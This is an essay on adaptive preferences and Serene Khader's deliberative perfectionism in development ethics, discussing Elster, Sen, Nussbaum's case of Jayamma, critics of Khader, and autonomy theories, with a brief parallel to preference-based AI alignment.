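# Deliberative perfectionism: responding to adaptive preferences by deliberation and wider options, in development practice and in AI

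## Preferences shaped by deprivation

Deliberative perfectionism is a way of responding, in development ethics, to people whose preferences help keep them badly off. A woman may think it right that she gets less food than the men in her house, or regard her husband's violence as something wives put up with. The philosopher Serene Khader devised the approach for aid workers and officials who must decide how to respond to such preferences. Roughly, Khader advises them to discuss the preference with the woman, with a minimal standard of a decent life in mind, and to improve her options.

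Philosophers call a preference adaptive when limited options or bad conditions have shaped it. Adaptive preferences are a problem for anyone who relies on preferences to find out what is good for people, as economists usually do. Even a sincere preference can be a poor guide to a person's well-being, meaning how well her life goes for her. Relying on preferences is still reasonable as a rule, since a person normally knows more about her own life than any official does. A preference here is a ranking of one thing above another that, together with a person's beliefs, explains what she chooses. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), contrasts this with a usage championed by the economist Paul Samuelson, in which a preference is just the choice itself. That usage leaves out how a person ranks things she cannot choose, because a choice shows only how she ranks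 the things in her option set, meaning the options really open to her. If carrying bricks and cleaning houses are the only jobs available, a woman's choice to carry bricks doesn't show how she ranks it against nursing.

### The fox, the grapes and the poor

The term "adaptive preference" comes from the social theorist Jon Elster, who based it on the fable of the fox and the grapes. The fox cannot reach the grapes, decides that they are sour, and stops wanting them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), Elster used the fox to argue against utilitarianism, understood as the theory that a policy is good to the extent that it satisfies people's wants. On this theory, keeping the fox away from the grapes does him no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he doesn't want them because he was already convinced that he would never get them, so it is hard to see how his indifference could justify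 keeping them from him. On Elster's account, the fox downgrades the grapes without being aware of it, so his case differs from learning by experience that grapes are unpleasant and from deliberately training oneself to want less.

Elster's complaint is about autonomy, a person's government of her own life. On a procedural account, autonomy depends only on how she formed a preference, or whether she endorses it on reflection. On a substantive account, it also depends on what she prefers, or what the preference shows about how she regards herself, so a carefully considered wish to be somebody's servant might still not be autonomous. Elster's test is procedural, and Nussbaum thinks it rules out far too many preferences. Children give up wanting to fly like birds, and Nussbaum gave up wanting to be the best opera singer in the world. These changes have the same structure as the fox's, and people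 are mostly better off for them. It is worse for a serf to stop wanting political equality because equality matters more than flying, but Elster cannot say so without some account of which goods are important.

The economist Amartya Sen came to the subject through a more practical problem, measuring poverty. In *The Standard of Living*, lectures he gave in March 1985, he considered whether any of the three things economists have meant by "utility" (pleasure, the fulfilment of desires, and choice) could measure how well a person lives. Against pleasure as a measure, Sen describes a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made content with his lot. He finds it unbelievable that this man is doing well just because he is content. Desire is a little better as a measure, since people tend to desire what they value, but desiring also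 takes hope, and people who expect disappointment learn to want only what they can get. Sen refuses to count the satisfaction of their few wants as equal to the satisfaction of a confident person's many. Choice has much of the same trouble as desire, and people also choose things for reasons other than their own good, such as national pride or the benefit of a great-aunt.

Sen accepts that desires are some evidence of what a person values, but he argues that this evidence is biased and makes the worst off look better off than they are. He would rather look directly at what people are able to do and be, including whether they can feed themselves properly, avoid preventable illness, read, and appear in public without shame.

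Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, attributes this kind of adaptation to habit, resignation, ignorance that things could change, and a belief that the existing order is legitimate. For someone with these attitudes, wanting less makes good sense because it spares them frustration. Their case differs from that of the fox, who is mistaken about the grapes.

In the same paper, Sen describes how adapted preferences help to keep people deprived. He treats a household as a group whose members gain by cooperating but have conflicting interests over who gets what, and he models the outcome as a kind of bargain. Other things being equal, if one member values her own well-being less, the bargain either stays the same or shifts against her. Her losses then weaken her position in later bargains, because a woman who gets less schooling, or no chance of paid work, has less to fall back on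 if cooperation fails. Sen specifies only the direction of these effects, not a full model, but that is enough to show that wanting little can be one of the causes of having little. It also explains why he doesn't accept the absence of protest as evidence that a household is equal.

The direct evidence for adaptation is weaker than the argument for it. Nussbaum reports a survey, also used by Sen, from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. In it, 45.6% of widowers ranked their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5% of widows, none of whom chose "indifferent". The gap is striking because widows in India tend to be particularly deprived in health and nutrition. But as Nussbaum presents it, that deprivation is generally true of widows rather than shown for these women in particular. The survey also recorded how they judged their health, which is not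 quite the same as what they wanted.

Later work also covers richer countries. In *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns describes Tania Burchardt's analysis of a study that follows British people born in 1970. Burchardt found that among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to. Robeyns also cites David Clark, who found in 2009 that evidence from development studies gave the adaptation argument only limited support. She concludes that adaptation is real, but that scholars should be careful not to assume it is present when it isn't.

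### Jayamma at the brick kiln

Nussbaum's best example is Jayamma, a woman who lived in a squatters' settlement in Trivandrum, Kerala, in south India. For about forty-five years she carried 500 to 700 bricks a day at a kiln, balancing twenty at a time on a plank on her head. She never earned more than five rupees a day. Men did this work for a while and then moved on to moulding bricks or loading the kiln, jobs that were lighter and safer and paid up to twice as much. Employers never considered women for those jobs and never let them learn the skills. Jayamma's husband spent his wages on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework.

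According to Nussbaum, Jayamma didn't protest against any of this or think it was wrong. She accepted it as the way things were. Nussbaum compares her with Vasanti, a woman in Gujarat who stayed for years with a violent husband but always thought the violence was bad. On Nussbaum's reading, neither woman saw herself as having rights that somebody was violating. Jayamma also didn't see her situation as bad, so her adaptation went deeper.

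Nussbaum describes Jayamma differently in *Feminism and International Development*, the introduction to the same book, than in the chapter on adaptive preferences. There she writes that Jayamma "feels she has a bad deal" but sees no way of changing it. Jayamma's view had adapted if she thought that lower pay for heavier work was fine, but if she thought it was a bad deal and took it anyway, the problem was her limited options, and there may have been nothing wrong with her preferences. She had decent reasons for staying at the kiln, since the work was regular, unlike farm or construction work, and she could bring her children along. She also had political opinions, and refused to become a domestic servant partly because, as she put it, a servant is allied with an enemy class. The two descriptions can be reconciled, since a person can feel hard done by without thinking that she has a claim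 to anything better, and that is probably what Nussbaum has in mind. But a visitor to the kiln who saw only that Jayamma kept quiet and kept working could not have told whether her preferences had adapted.

### Deference and override

Suppose a development worker has money to train women as brick moulders, but Jayamma says that moulding is men's work and she would rather carry bricks. A practitioner (a development worker, clinician or official who is thinking of intervening) has two obvious responses. The first is deference, or acting on the stated preference as it stands. The worker would thank Jayamma and train someone else. The second is override, or acting against the preference for the person's own good and without her agreement. The worker might get the kiln owner to stop hiring Jayamma as a carrier until she has taken the course.

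Deference respects Jayamma as the authority on her own life and imposes nothing alien on her. Nussbaum calls the corresponding political theory "subjective welfarism", on which all existing preferences count equally and good policy adds them up. She objects that a consistent welfarist would have to leave an unjust wage structure alone because Jayamma has accepted it. The same objection applies to the case of some severely malnourished women Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh, whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they didn't think of their conditions as unhealthy, so a welfarist would have had to say that they didn't need the water. Deference is therefore less neutral than it looks, because it treats a preference formed under an unfair arrangement as a reason to keep that arrangement.

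Override is a form of paternalism, which is interference with a person's choices for her own good without her consent. Its theoretical counterpart is what Nussbaum calls "platonism", the view that actual desires have basically no bearing on what is good. The motive is a serious concern for justice, but a practitioner who overrides Jayamma treats her as unable to judge her own life, while knowing much less than she does about her husband, her neighbours and the kiln owner. A platonist also gives no weight to the fact that the women in Andhra Pradesh were pleased with the changes and wouldn't have gone back, which seems plainly relevant.

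Some economists have tried to avoid the problem by correcting preferences before counting them. John Harsanyi proposed counting a person's "true" preferences, the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible, and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Nussbaum replies that the last condition relies on an unstated theory of the good. Her example is the Self-Employed Women's Association, a union in Ahmedabad, whose members watched videos of women like themselves doing new and daring things and gained the confidence to try. Most people would say the women's preferences had improved. Videos can just as effectively teach women to hide in the house all day, but most people wouldn't call that an improvement. They judge the two cases differently because they think self-respect and earning one's own living are good.

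Making that judgement openly means accepting some perfectionism, the view that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Perfectionism does not entail paternalism. Someone can believe that literacy is good for everybody and still think it wrong to force anyone to attend classes, and Nussbaum proposes that governments secure the opportunity and leave people free not to use it. Not everyone agrees that perfectionism is necessary. Khader has argued that if development agencies aimed at satisfying preferences, they would be obliged to fulfil deformed ones, but Baber (2017) replies in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* that this criticism depends on a questionable understanding of preference utilitarianism.

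Khader makes her proposal in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), a book about development work with poor and oppressed women in the global South. Her examples include women who accept a smaller share of the household's food, approve of genital cutting, or are fatalistic about their own poverty. She calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with basic flourishing, it formed in bad conditions, and the person might revise it in better ones. As Anne Cudd summarises the proposal in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, public institutions should intervene, starting from an intentionally vague and minimal idea of flourishing. They should then deliberate with the women concerned about what flourishing means in that place and how to bring it about. Khader sees these women as agents who make reasonable choices from poor options, and she does not want practitioners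 to treat them as irrational or as dupes of their cultures. Cudd disagrees with parts of the argument but thinks it should apply equally to oppression and deprivation elsewhere.

Designers of AI systems that act on users' preferences face the same dilemma. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) observes that the dominant way to align language models is to train them on human preferences. A system that faithfully serves an adapted preference may help to keep its user deprived, but one that acts on someone else's idea of the user's good risks what *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) calls unjustified paternalism. For example, a relative might install a monitoring system to protect a person who cares more about privacy than safety.

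## Khader's definition and its standard of basic flourishing

A visitor who saw only Jayamma's silence could not have told whether her preferences had adapted. Khader's 2011 definition lists what else the visitor would need to know. As Cudd quotes it in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it has three conditions, which are easier to follow with names:

- The flourishing condition: the preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing.
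- The formation condition: it formed under conditions that are themselves bad for basic flourishing.
- The revision condition: "we believe people might be persuaded to transform" it, after normative scrutiny and exposure to better conditions.

Khader writes only "adaptive preferences" in that passage, but she means the inappropriate ones. A preference has to meet all three conditions to count as one.

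Unlike Elster's account of the fox and the grapes, Khader's definition doesn't require a preference to be irrational, to form unconsciously or to involve downgrading an unavailable option. As Robeyns notes, Khader argues that some cases usually called adaptive preferences don't fit Elster's concept. A woman who has never seen a clinic hasn't considered one and downgraded it, and a mother who eats last may know exactly why she does it.

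### What each condition excludes

The flourishing condition does the most to determine which preferences count as adaptive. Basic flourishing is a minimum level of well-being across the main areas of life, such as health, safety and education. "Inconsistent" is most naturally read to mean that acting on the preference keeps the person below that minimum in at least one area. This answers Nussbaum's complaint about Elster, since a person can have a decent life without being an opera singer. The condition also keeps most of what poor people want from being classed as adaptive. A woman in a squatters' settlement may enjoy gossiping at the pump, pray a great deal and hope that her daughter becomes a nurse. There is nothing wrong with these preferences, even though they formed in bad conditions.

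Whether a preference conflicts with basic flourishing also depends on where the person lives. A dislike of boiling water is dangerous in a village where people drink from a pond, but harmless in a town with clean tap water. So a practitioner cannot rely on a fixed list of bad preferences.

Khader (2009) had already argued, in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, that identifying adaptive preferences requires a theory of the good. She grants that treating these preferences as failures of autonomy is appealing because it seems to avoid taking sides between moral views. But she finds that this approach picks out the wrong preferences and gives public institutions poor guidance.

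The formation condition excludes self-harming preferences that have nothing to do with deprivation. A well-paid lawyer who smokes forty cigarettes a day, or a mountaineer who keeps climbing after losing several toes, may well end up below the minimum in health. Without this condition, the definition would give public institutions a reason to look into everyone's bad habits. But the condition doesn't require poverty, since a rich woman whose husband rarely lets her leave the house also forms her preferences in conditions that are bad for flourishing.

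Khader writes that these preferences form "under" bad conditions, not that the conditions cause them. According to Cudd, she does this to avoid suggesting that people with such preferences are mere victims of their conditions. In Khader's account, conditions limit what a person can get, what she knows about and what her neighbours will tolerate, and she makes up her mind within those limits. Jayamma and Vasanti both lived with serious injustice but came to different views of it, which suggests that conditions alone don't determine preferences. This matters in practice because, if they did, a practitioner would only need to change the conditions and would have no reason to ask the woman what she thought.

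The revision condition excludes preferences that a person would keep even after thinking them over in a better situation. "Normative scrutiny" means asking whether something is worth wanting, not only how to get it. For example, a girl might turn down a place at school because she thinks girls have no use for schooling. Asking her why her brother's education should count for more than hers would be normative scrutiny, whereas telling her about jobs open to women who can read would be giving her information.

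Read literally, though, the revision condition excludes very little. Almost anybody *might* be persuaded to change almost any preference.

### The 2012 restatement

Khader's 2012 article *Must Theorising about Adaptive Preferences Deny Women's Agency?* gives a tighter definition. It defines an adaptive preference as one that is incompatible with a person's basic welfare and "causally related to the conditions of oppression under which it formed". It can be a higher-order preference, meaning one about one's own preferences, such as a wish to mind a husband's temper less. One way a preference can be causally related to oppression is that it would disappear with more exposure to better conditions or to moral or nonmoral facts.

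The two versions will usually give the same answer, but they differ in three ways that matter later. Under the 2011 version, a preference's status depends partly on what "we" believe about the person, so two practitioners with different expectations could classify the same preference differently and neither would be mistaken. That is strange for a definition, although it may be harmless in a working rule. Under the 2012 version, the status depends on what would happen to the preference, which a practitioner can get wrong. Exposure to better conditions *or* to the facts may also be enough under the 2012 version, whereas the 2011 version specifies scrutiny *and* better conditions. Finally, the 2012 version refers to preferences formed under oppression, which is narrower than the bad conditions in the 2011 version. Herders who have got used to hunger after a run of droughts meet the 2011 formation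 condition, but it is doubtful that anyone has oppressed them.

The word "causally" need not be a retreat from Khader's earlier caution, though it may seem like one. Someone who carries an umbrella because it is raining would leave it at home on a dry day. Her choice is causally related to the weather, but she is still acting sensibly and for her own reasons. A preference can depend on oppression in the same way. The 2012 version requires that kind of dependence but does not specify how much thought the person put into her response.

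### A standard that is basic, minimally justified and vague

Everything so far relies on the idea of basic flourishing, which Khader deliberately leaves thin.

The standard is *basic* because it sets a minimum. A practitioner who uses it should not ask whether a woman's life is as good as it could be, or whether she would be happier as an engineer. A nun who owns nothing and a mother who gives up paid work may both be above that minimum. If they are, the definition does not apply to them, even if the practitioner dislikes their choices.

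The standard is minimal in its justification as well as its content. Khader wants people to be able to accept it without first agreeing on why it is correct. For example, people can agree that everybody should have enough to eat, whether they believe this because God entrusted us with our bodies, because hunger hurts, or because hunger is an insult to human dignity. If the standard depended on Aristotle's theory of human nature, people who reject that theory would not accept it.

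This makes the standard easier to accept, but it does less for the person whose preference is under discussion. In a 2014 article, the philosopher Rosa Terlazzo distinguishes two kinds of respect for persons. She thinks an acceptable account of adaptive preferences must show people both, and argues that Nussbaum's perfectionist account shows them only one. Khader's account is also perfectionist, so it faces a similar worry. A woman who disagrees with the content of the standard won't be comforted that the people applying it to her accept it for many different reasons. Khader's answer has to depend on practitioners discussing the standard with her before they reach any conclusion.

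Finally, the standard is *vague*, in the sense of being general. "Adequate nourishment" doesn't specify an amount of food, because that varies with a person's work, the climate and whether she is pregnant. "Being able to move about safely" could mean street lighting in one town and a trusted bus driver in another. This vagueness leaves room for ways of living that a practitioner has never come across. But somebody has to fill in the details, and a careless practitioner will fill them in with whatever she is used to at home. Cudd reports that Khader thinks it more important to understand how outsiders mistake unfamiliar flourishing for a lack of flourishing than to work out a full theory of flourishing.

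Nussbaum does offer a list of what she calls the central human capabilities, the things everyone should be able to do and be. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), she admits that the list goes against many preferences women seem to have about their own lives, and that many women still do not pursue some of the items on it. Her answer is again that governments should provide only the opportunity to pursue them.

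Khader gives no full list of what basic flourishing includes. She thinks people from different cultures should decide this by deliberating together, for two reasons. A philosopher working alone is likely to overlook goods that matter in other cultures and to mistake local habits for human needs. A standard for judging people's preferences also has more authority if people like them helped to write it, which is relevant to the charge that perfectionism in development is cultural imperialism.

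Using deliberation to set the standard of basic flourishing is circular, because some of the people deliberating will have adapted preferences of their own, and one would need the standard to know whose contributions to discount. The circularity is probably not vicious, since people from different places have adapted to different things. A woman who takes it for granted that wives eat last will meet women who find that outrageous, and she may find their tolerance of lonely old age outrageous. The participants can start from the few things that hardly anyone disputes, such as that chronic hunger is bad, and revise from there. But this only works if the deliberation is cross-cultural, because people who have all adapted to the same thing wouldn't notice that they had.

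### Deep preferences

Khader wants practitioners to help people get what they want most deeply, rather than replace what they want with what is good for them. She thinks that in most cases these deepest wants will include basic flourishing.

A deep preference is one that a person would keep under conditions conducive to flourishing that she recognises as such. Depth is therefore different from strength. A person may fiercely defend a preference that she would drop within a month of moving to a city, or barely mention one that would survive any change in her life. The definition also requires that she recognise the conditions as conducive to flourishing. Suppose an agency opens a good free clinic and a woman stays away because she believes that its staff sterilise patients without asking. Her conditions have nominally improved, but she has no reason to treat the clinic as an option, so we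 cannot infer from her staying away how much she cares about her health.

Khader links deep preferences to the standard through what she calls the Flourishing Claim, that people generally pursue their own basic flourishing. If that is true, a preference that keeps someone hungry or ill is surprising and probably has an explanation, such as a lack of alternatives or a belief that nobody gave her a reason to question. The claim also makes deliberation promising, because the practitioner can expect to find something in the woman's own outlook that favours the change. It weakens the charge of paternalism too, because helping someone towards something she deeply wants is very different from forcing an unwanted good on her.

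Khader supports the Flourishing Claim by arguing that people with inappropriately adaptive preferences fail to desire their own good in some respects but not others. A woman who thinks her husband is entitled to the best food may still insist on resting when she is ill, or hide some of her earnings from him. Cudd agrees that this selectiveness is important, although she doubts that the theorists Khader criticises had overlooked it. It fits the claim well, but the evidence comes from cases in the development literature, and nobody picked those cases to test how often people pursue their own flourishing.

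The claim that people pursue flourishing when conditions are good also risks being true by definition, as it would be if "flourishing" just meant whatever people pursue in those conditions. The claim has content only if there is an independent standard of flourishing. A vague standard gives it some content, but the vaguer the standard, the easier it becomes to describe any choice as a way of pursuing flourishing. This isn't a serious problem for the most basic goods, because it is hard to describe severe malnutrition as an unfamiliar form of health.

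"Generally" allows for exceptions, which Khader admits are the difficult cases for her theory. Suppose a woman who grew up hungry took up severe religious fasting. She now has plenty of food, a good doctor and a family that wants her to eat, and she has discussed her fasting with others for years. She still fasts, and it is ruining her health. Her preference conflicts with basic flourishing and formed in bad conditions, but she has kept it since her conditions improved. It is a deep preference, so it fails the revision condition and is not inappropriately adaptive.

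Khader's perfectionism still implies that the fasting is bad for this woman, even though her preference isn't the kind the theory tells practitioners to change. That seems to be the right result, but it is unclear how a perfectionist can justify it. The obvious justification, that a preference she has kept through all of that is really her own, sounds like an appeal to autonomy, which Khader's definition was supposed to avoid.

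Cudd proposes asking instead how such people's preferences harm others by reinforcing oppression. If the fasting woman also teaches her daughters that good women eat little, a practitioner has a reason to act for the daughters' sake, whatever their mother would want in better conditions. This is a good reason, and Khader could accept it, but it doesn't help the practitioner decide what to do for the mother's own good.

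### The villagers in Andhra Pradesh

The women whom Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh show how the conditions work together, and also where they are hard to apply.

It isn't obvious which preference the flourishing condition should assess. Nussbaum reports that the women apparently felt no anger about their physical situation, but an absence of anger doesn't rank one thing above another, as a preference does. The most plausible candidate is a preference for carrying on as they were over putting time and effort into demanding something else. That preference conflicts with basic flourishing because it helped keep them malnourished and without reliable clean water, and any reasonable version of this vague standard would include food and water.

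The women's case easily meets the formation condition, because they formed their views while underfed and drinking bad water, in a village where they had nothing better to compare their lives with.

The women did revise their preferences. Nussbaum writes that their discontent went "way up" after the government's consciousness-raising programme. They protested to the local government and asked for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Since they were still asking for these things, the full improvement in their conditions cannot have changed their minds, and the programme must have caused much of the change. They approved of the change afterwards, which fits the idea that their deep preferences had favoured health all along.

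Baber denies that the same women's preferences were deformed. Baber defines a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another after due deliberation and with all the relevant information, so someone can have a preference without knowing it. A student who picks Spanish because she has never heard of Sanskrit may prefer Sanskrit, if she would pick it once she knew about it. By the same reasoning, the village women preferred healthy conditions even while they put up with unhealthy ones. In Baber's view, they were rational choosers who needed to know what was available, and they learned this from the programme.

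Part of this dispute is about the word "preference". Baber counts only well-informed preferences as preferences, so by that definition what the programme changed cannot have been a preference. Khader uses the word for what people prefer under their current conditions, and asks whether better conditions would change it. A deep preference in Khader's sense is quite close to what Baber calls a preference. They also agree on much of what should be done in practice, since Baber too wants people in bad conditions to have more options.

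But whether information was enough is also a question of fact. If a health worker told the women that dirty water was making their children ill and they started demanding clean water the next day, Baber's description is simpler and more respectful. If some of them understood the medical facts and still thought that women should make do with what was left over, somebody would have had to question that belief too. Nussbaum describes the programme as taking "a normative approach based on an idea of good human functioning", which suggests that it did more than hand out facts, but her report doesn't separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the rest. Information may well explain most of the change in the women's attitudes to water and less of the change in their attitudes to food, because how a family divides its food usually depends on ideas about who deserves what.

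Khader's 2012 definition covers the case either way, because it counts a preference as adaptive if exposure to the facts alone would make it disappear. But it also includes many preferences that come from plain ignorance, as long as the ignorance is harmful and somehow due to oppression.

### Is adaptation the problem?

In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), Dale Dorsey argues that if adaptive preferences are problematic, it cannot be because they are adaptive.

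Once we have said what is wrong with a preference, its origin in deprivation seems to add nothing. Suppose two sisters-in-law both eat last and least, and both are anaemic. One grew up in a family that never had enough food, and she learned early that girls should not ask for more. The other grew up with plenty and adopted the practice as an adult, from a devotional book. Only the first has adapted to deprivation. But if her preference is bad because it makes her ill, so is her sister-in-law's. If it is bad because she has never thought it through, the same could be true of someone with any history.

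A defender of Khader can accept most of this. Under her flourishing condition, the preference is already bad because it conflicts with a decent life. The formation condition concerns evidence. A woman's preference for something is normally a reason to think it is good for her, but that reason is much weaker if she never had a chance to find out what the alternative was like. The revision condition concerns how to respond. Food and conversation may well change the first woman's mind, but the second has already had plenty of both. A clinic should still offer iron tablets to both women, since Khader's conditions are for deciding whose preferences to discuss and how, and nobody should have to pass a test of adaptiveness to be given medicine.

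Dorsey's argument still weakens Khader's position, because it means that "inappropriately adaptive" doesn't name a special way in which a preference can be bad. The term is closer to a diagnosis that combines a harm with a likely history and a likely remedy. A development worker can accept this, but it is a serious setback for someone who wants a theory of well-being and hopes to discount certain preferences because they are adaptive.

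### When deprivation changes what is good for someone

Terlazzo raises a different difficulty in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017), where "prudentially bad" means bad for the person herself. Some experiences are transformative, meaning that they profoundly change a person's values, and growing up in deprivation could be one of them. If so, Terlazzo argues, getting what she now prefers may be better for the person she has become than getting what she would have preferred otherwise. But a different transformation might have been better for the person she was before, so the adaptive preference is still objectionable from that earlier point of view.

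A woman of seventy might have married at fourteen and spent her life looking after her husband's family. She might take great pride in this, and her friends might know her for it. Even if she would have had a better life as a teacher, a practitioner wouldn't necessarily make her better off now by persuading her that the last fifty-six years had been a mistake.

Terlazzo's argument is a strong objection to the idea that adaptive preferences are always bad to satisfy. It is weaker against Khader, because her standard sets only a minimum. The old woman's pride in her work doesn't conflict with basic flourishing, though eating too little would. The argument is strongest for goods such as independence or education, whose value to a person depends a good deal on the rest of her life. It is weakest for food, water and freedom from violence, since dirty water, for example, is unsafe to drink whatever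 a person values. The argument does give practitioners a reason to consider the burden that revising preferences places on a person, and a particularly good reason to help girls, whom deprivation has not yet transformed.

Begon (2015) offers another reply in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, arguing that critics confuse two senses of the term. In one sense, an adaptive preference is an unreliable guide to a person's best interests, which people often take to imply that she is irrational. In the other, it is an unreliable guide to what she is entitled to in a fair distribution, which implies nothing about her rationality. Begon applies this distinction to disability, and argues that theorists of justice may set aside some disabled people's preferences when deciding what society owes them, without disrespecting their rationality or culture.

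The same goes for the woman of seventy. She may be content and better off as she is, but she is still entitled to a pension and to a say in how her family spends its money. That entitlement justifies giving her options, but it doesn't show that her preferences ought to change. Begon's distinction therefore supports only part of Khader's argument, and she needs the flourishing condition for the rest.

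### Knowing in advance who would revise

We know that the women in Andhra Pradesh would revise their preferences because they did. A practitioner who has just arrived in another village has to decide what to do before anyone there has revised theirs.

A practitioner has some evidence about whether a woman would change her preference in better conditions. If the Flourishing Claim is right, most people whose preferences keep them ill or hungry would do so, and the practitioner can start from that expectation. She may also know what women in a similar village did after a similar programme. The woman may also want things that fit badly with the preference, for example if she says that schooling is wasted on girls but is secretly teaching her niece to read. Such evidence can support a reasonable guess, but it cannot establish what this particular woman would do in a life she has never had. The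 2011 wording seems to allow for that uncertainty by using "we believe" and "might". A preference that appears to meet the conditions is therefore best treated as suspect, which is only a reason to start a conversation.

The conversation and the improved conditions then provide better evidence, but that evidence is still easy to misread. Because the practitioner controls the money, a woman may say she has changed her mind when she hasn't. Or her preference may really change because she has adapted to her new surroundings, as she had to the old ones. In that case the change doesn't by itself show that the new preference is more truly hers. Khader can reply that the new preference is at least compatible with a decent life, but that reply relies on the flourishing condition again.

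The more dangerous error comes when the woman's preference doesn't change. The practitioner could conclude that the preference is deep and leave it alone. Or she could decide that conditions were not yet good enough, or that the woman failed to recognise how good they were, and carry on. Both explanations will sometimes be correct. But a practitioner who can always give the second one can never find out that she was wrong about another person's deep preferences. To guard against this, she could say at the start, preferably to the woman herself, what improvements she has in mind and how long she will wait before accepting a refusal.

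## Why Khader does not treat the problem as a lack of autonomy

A practitioner who waits to see whether a woman keeps her preference in better conditions seems to be asking whether the preference is really the woman's own. Many philosophers would say the practitioner should have asked this from the start. If Jayamma accepted low pay only because she couldn't picture anything else, perhaps she wasn't governing her own life. Philosophers call this kind of failure an autonomy deficit. Other examples are choosing without reflection or because of manipulation.

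Khader thinks that a lack of autonomy isn't what makes a preference inappropriately adaptive, and that practitioners who look for a lack of autonomy will question the wrong people and treat them badly. She doesn't have to claim that everyone with an inappropriately adaptive preference is autonomous. Some of them surely aren't, but neither are some rich people.

### How a woman made up her mind

According to Cudd's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Khader considers three procedural theories of autonomy, which, like Elster's, disregard the content of a preference. She rejects each as intuitively implausible, unsuited to development practice or morally objectionable.

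A procedural theory of autonomy could pick out the wrong preferences. Suppose a mother who eats last has thought about it for years. She knows how it harms her, and she endorses it as what a decent mother does. Her neighbour boils the drinking water because her own mother did, and has never thought about it. If autonomy requires reflective endorsement, the mother's preference is autonomous and her neighbour's isn't. But the mother is the one with anaemia, and it would be absurd for a health worker to leave her alone and question the neighbour about her water instead.

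A stricter theory could require that a person has seriously imagined living some other way. By that standard the mother might lack autonomy, but so would most people in any settled community and many people who followed their parents into a profession. The theory would also be hard to use. A health worker can find out in a morning whether a woman is anaemic. To find out whether the woman formed her views about food autonomously, the health worker would need to know how she came to hold them twenty years ago, and would probably judge the women who talk most like herself to be autonomous.

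Tests of reflective skill also tend to rank deprived people below everyone else. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, notes that on many procedural theories oppressed people are especially likely to lack autonomy, because nobody encouraged them to develop the capacities for reflection or imagination that it requires. She accepts that this is a contingent fact and doesn't follow from the theories themselves. A procedural theorist could therefore reply that if deprivation does stunt these capacities, it is better to say so. That seems to me to answer only the charge of disrespect, and it doesn't help with the mother who has reflected perfectly well.

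### Putting good values or good conditions into autonomy

On a substantive theory, the mother can lack autonomy because of what she believes. If autonomy requires seeing oneself as other people's equal, a woman who thinks she deserves less food than her husband isn't autonomous. In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, Khader gives the example of the philosopher Natalie Stoljar, who argued that women don't act autonomously when they are strongly influenced by oppressive norms, such as the idea that having children matters more for women than education.

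If the mother's values make her non-autonomous, the obvious way for a practitioner to help her is to get her to drop them. According to Cudd, Khader finds this morally objectionable because it encourages people simply to abandon their existing systems of value. The mother's view about eating last may be tied to her religion, her standing with her in-laws and her idea of generosity. Some of these could support a change, since she can't look after anyone if she keeps fainting. A practitioner who sees her whole outlook as the defect is unlikely to notice that.

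Cudd thinks Khader is hypersensitive to cultural criticism that is reasonable, though painful. Cudd has a point, because a theory can classify a value as non-autonomous without requiring anyone to attack the culture it came from. But Khader also has an argument that doesn't depend on the effects of criticism. A girl might learn that earning money is wrong for women, and a boy might learn that he should earn money because he is a boy. Both would have absorbed what the people around them believe. Khader agrees that something is wrong with the girl's belief, but finds it strange to say that she lacks autonomy and the boy doesn't. If socialisation in itself undermined autonomy, neither of them would be autonomous, and it would be unclear why anyone should value autonomy.

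Some feminist philosophers therefore make decent social conditions part of autonomy itself. Khader calls these theories socially constitutive. The philosopher Marina Oshana describes two women who endorse being submissive housewives through the same psychological process, but one of them lives in a society that offers no way out. On a socially constitutive theory, the woman in the more just society can be more autonomous.

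Khader shows what is wrong with this by describing a teenage girl who accepts the husband her parents propose. There are no decent jobs for girls who finish school, and marriage offers some security. A socially constitutive theory implies that the girl isn't autonomous, which gives officials little reason to find out why she is leaving school. They may also conclude that stopping the marriage would increase her control over her own life by keeping her in school. But marriage may be her only way out of severe poverty. Khader wants early marriage to end, but she thinks that taking away the option of marriage may only make sense if the girl gets a realistic alternative that she recognises as one.

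Defenders of these theories have tried to avoid this conclusion. Stoljar says that women need the freedom not to follow oppressive norms, which doesn't mean that anyone should force them to use it. Catriona Mackenzie divides autonomy into self-governance, self-authorisation and self-determination, and assigns opportunities to self-determination. Khader grants that this division keeps opportunities separate from self-governance. But if both are parts of autonomy, it is unclear why officials shouldn't sacrifice some of the girl's self-governance to give her better opportunities. Mackenzie could give self-governance priority, but Khader thinks that this would be ad hoc, or would amount to admitting that self-governance is the core of autonomy. We can also say that the girl lacks opportunities without calling them autonomy. I find this argument convincing against socially constitutive theories,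 but it doesn't apply to procedural theories.

### The same problem in a clinic

Doctors have a stronger reason than aid workers to want a test of autonomy, because respect for a patient's autonomy is a central principle of medical ethics. If inappropriately adaptive preferences weren't autonomous, a doctor could refuse to act on them without violating that principle. Pennings and Symons (2022) conclude in *First among equals?* that it is very difficult to draw a systematic and principled line between these preferences and ordinary autonomous ones, especially a line that clinicians could use.

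In a summary of *Respect for autonomy in medical ethics*, Symons and Pennings (2022) describe a woman who keeps asking for cosmetic treatment because she has absorbed the idea that older women are ugly and not worth taking seriously. Other patients refuse treatment that would extend their lives but leave them disabled, because they share the common prejudice against disabled people. An account of autonomy would have to exclude these preferences, match people's moral intuitions about other cases, and be simple enough to use at a bedside. Symons and Pennings find it hard to meet all three demands at once. A test that excluded the woman's preference because she had absorbed a social norm would presumably also exclude many patients' preference for straight teeth.

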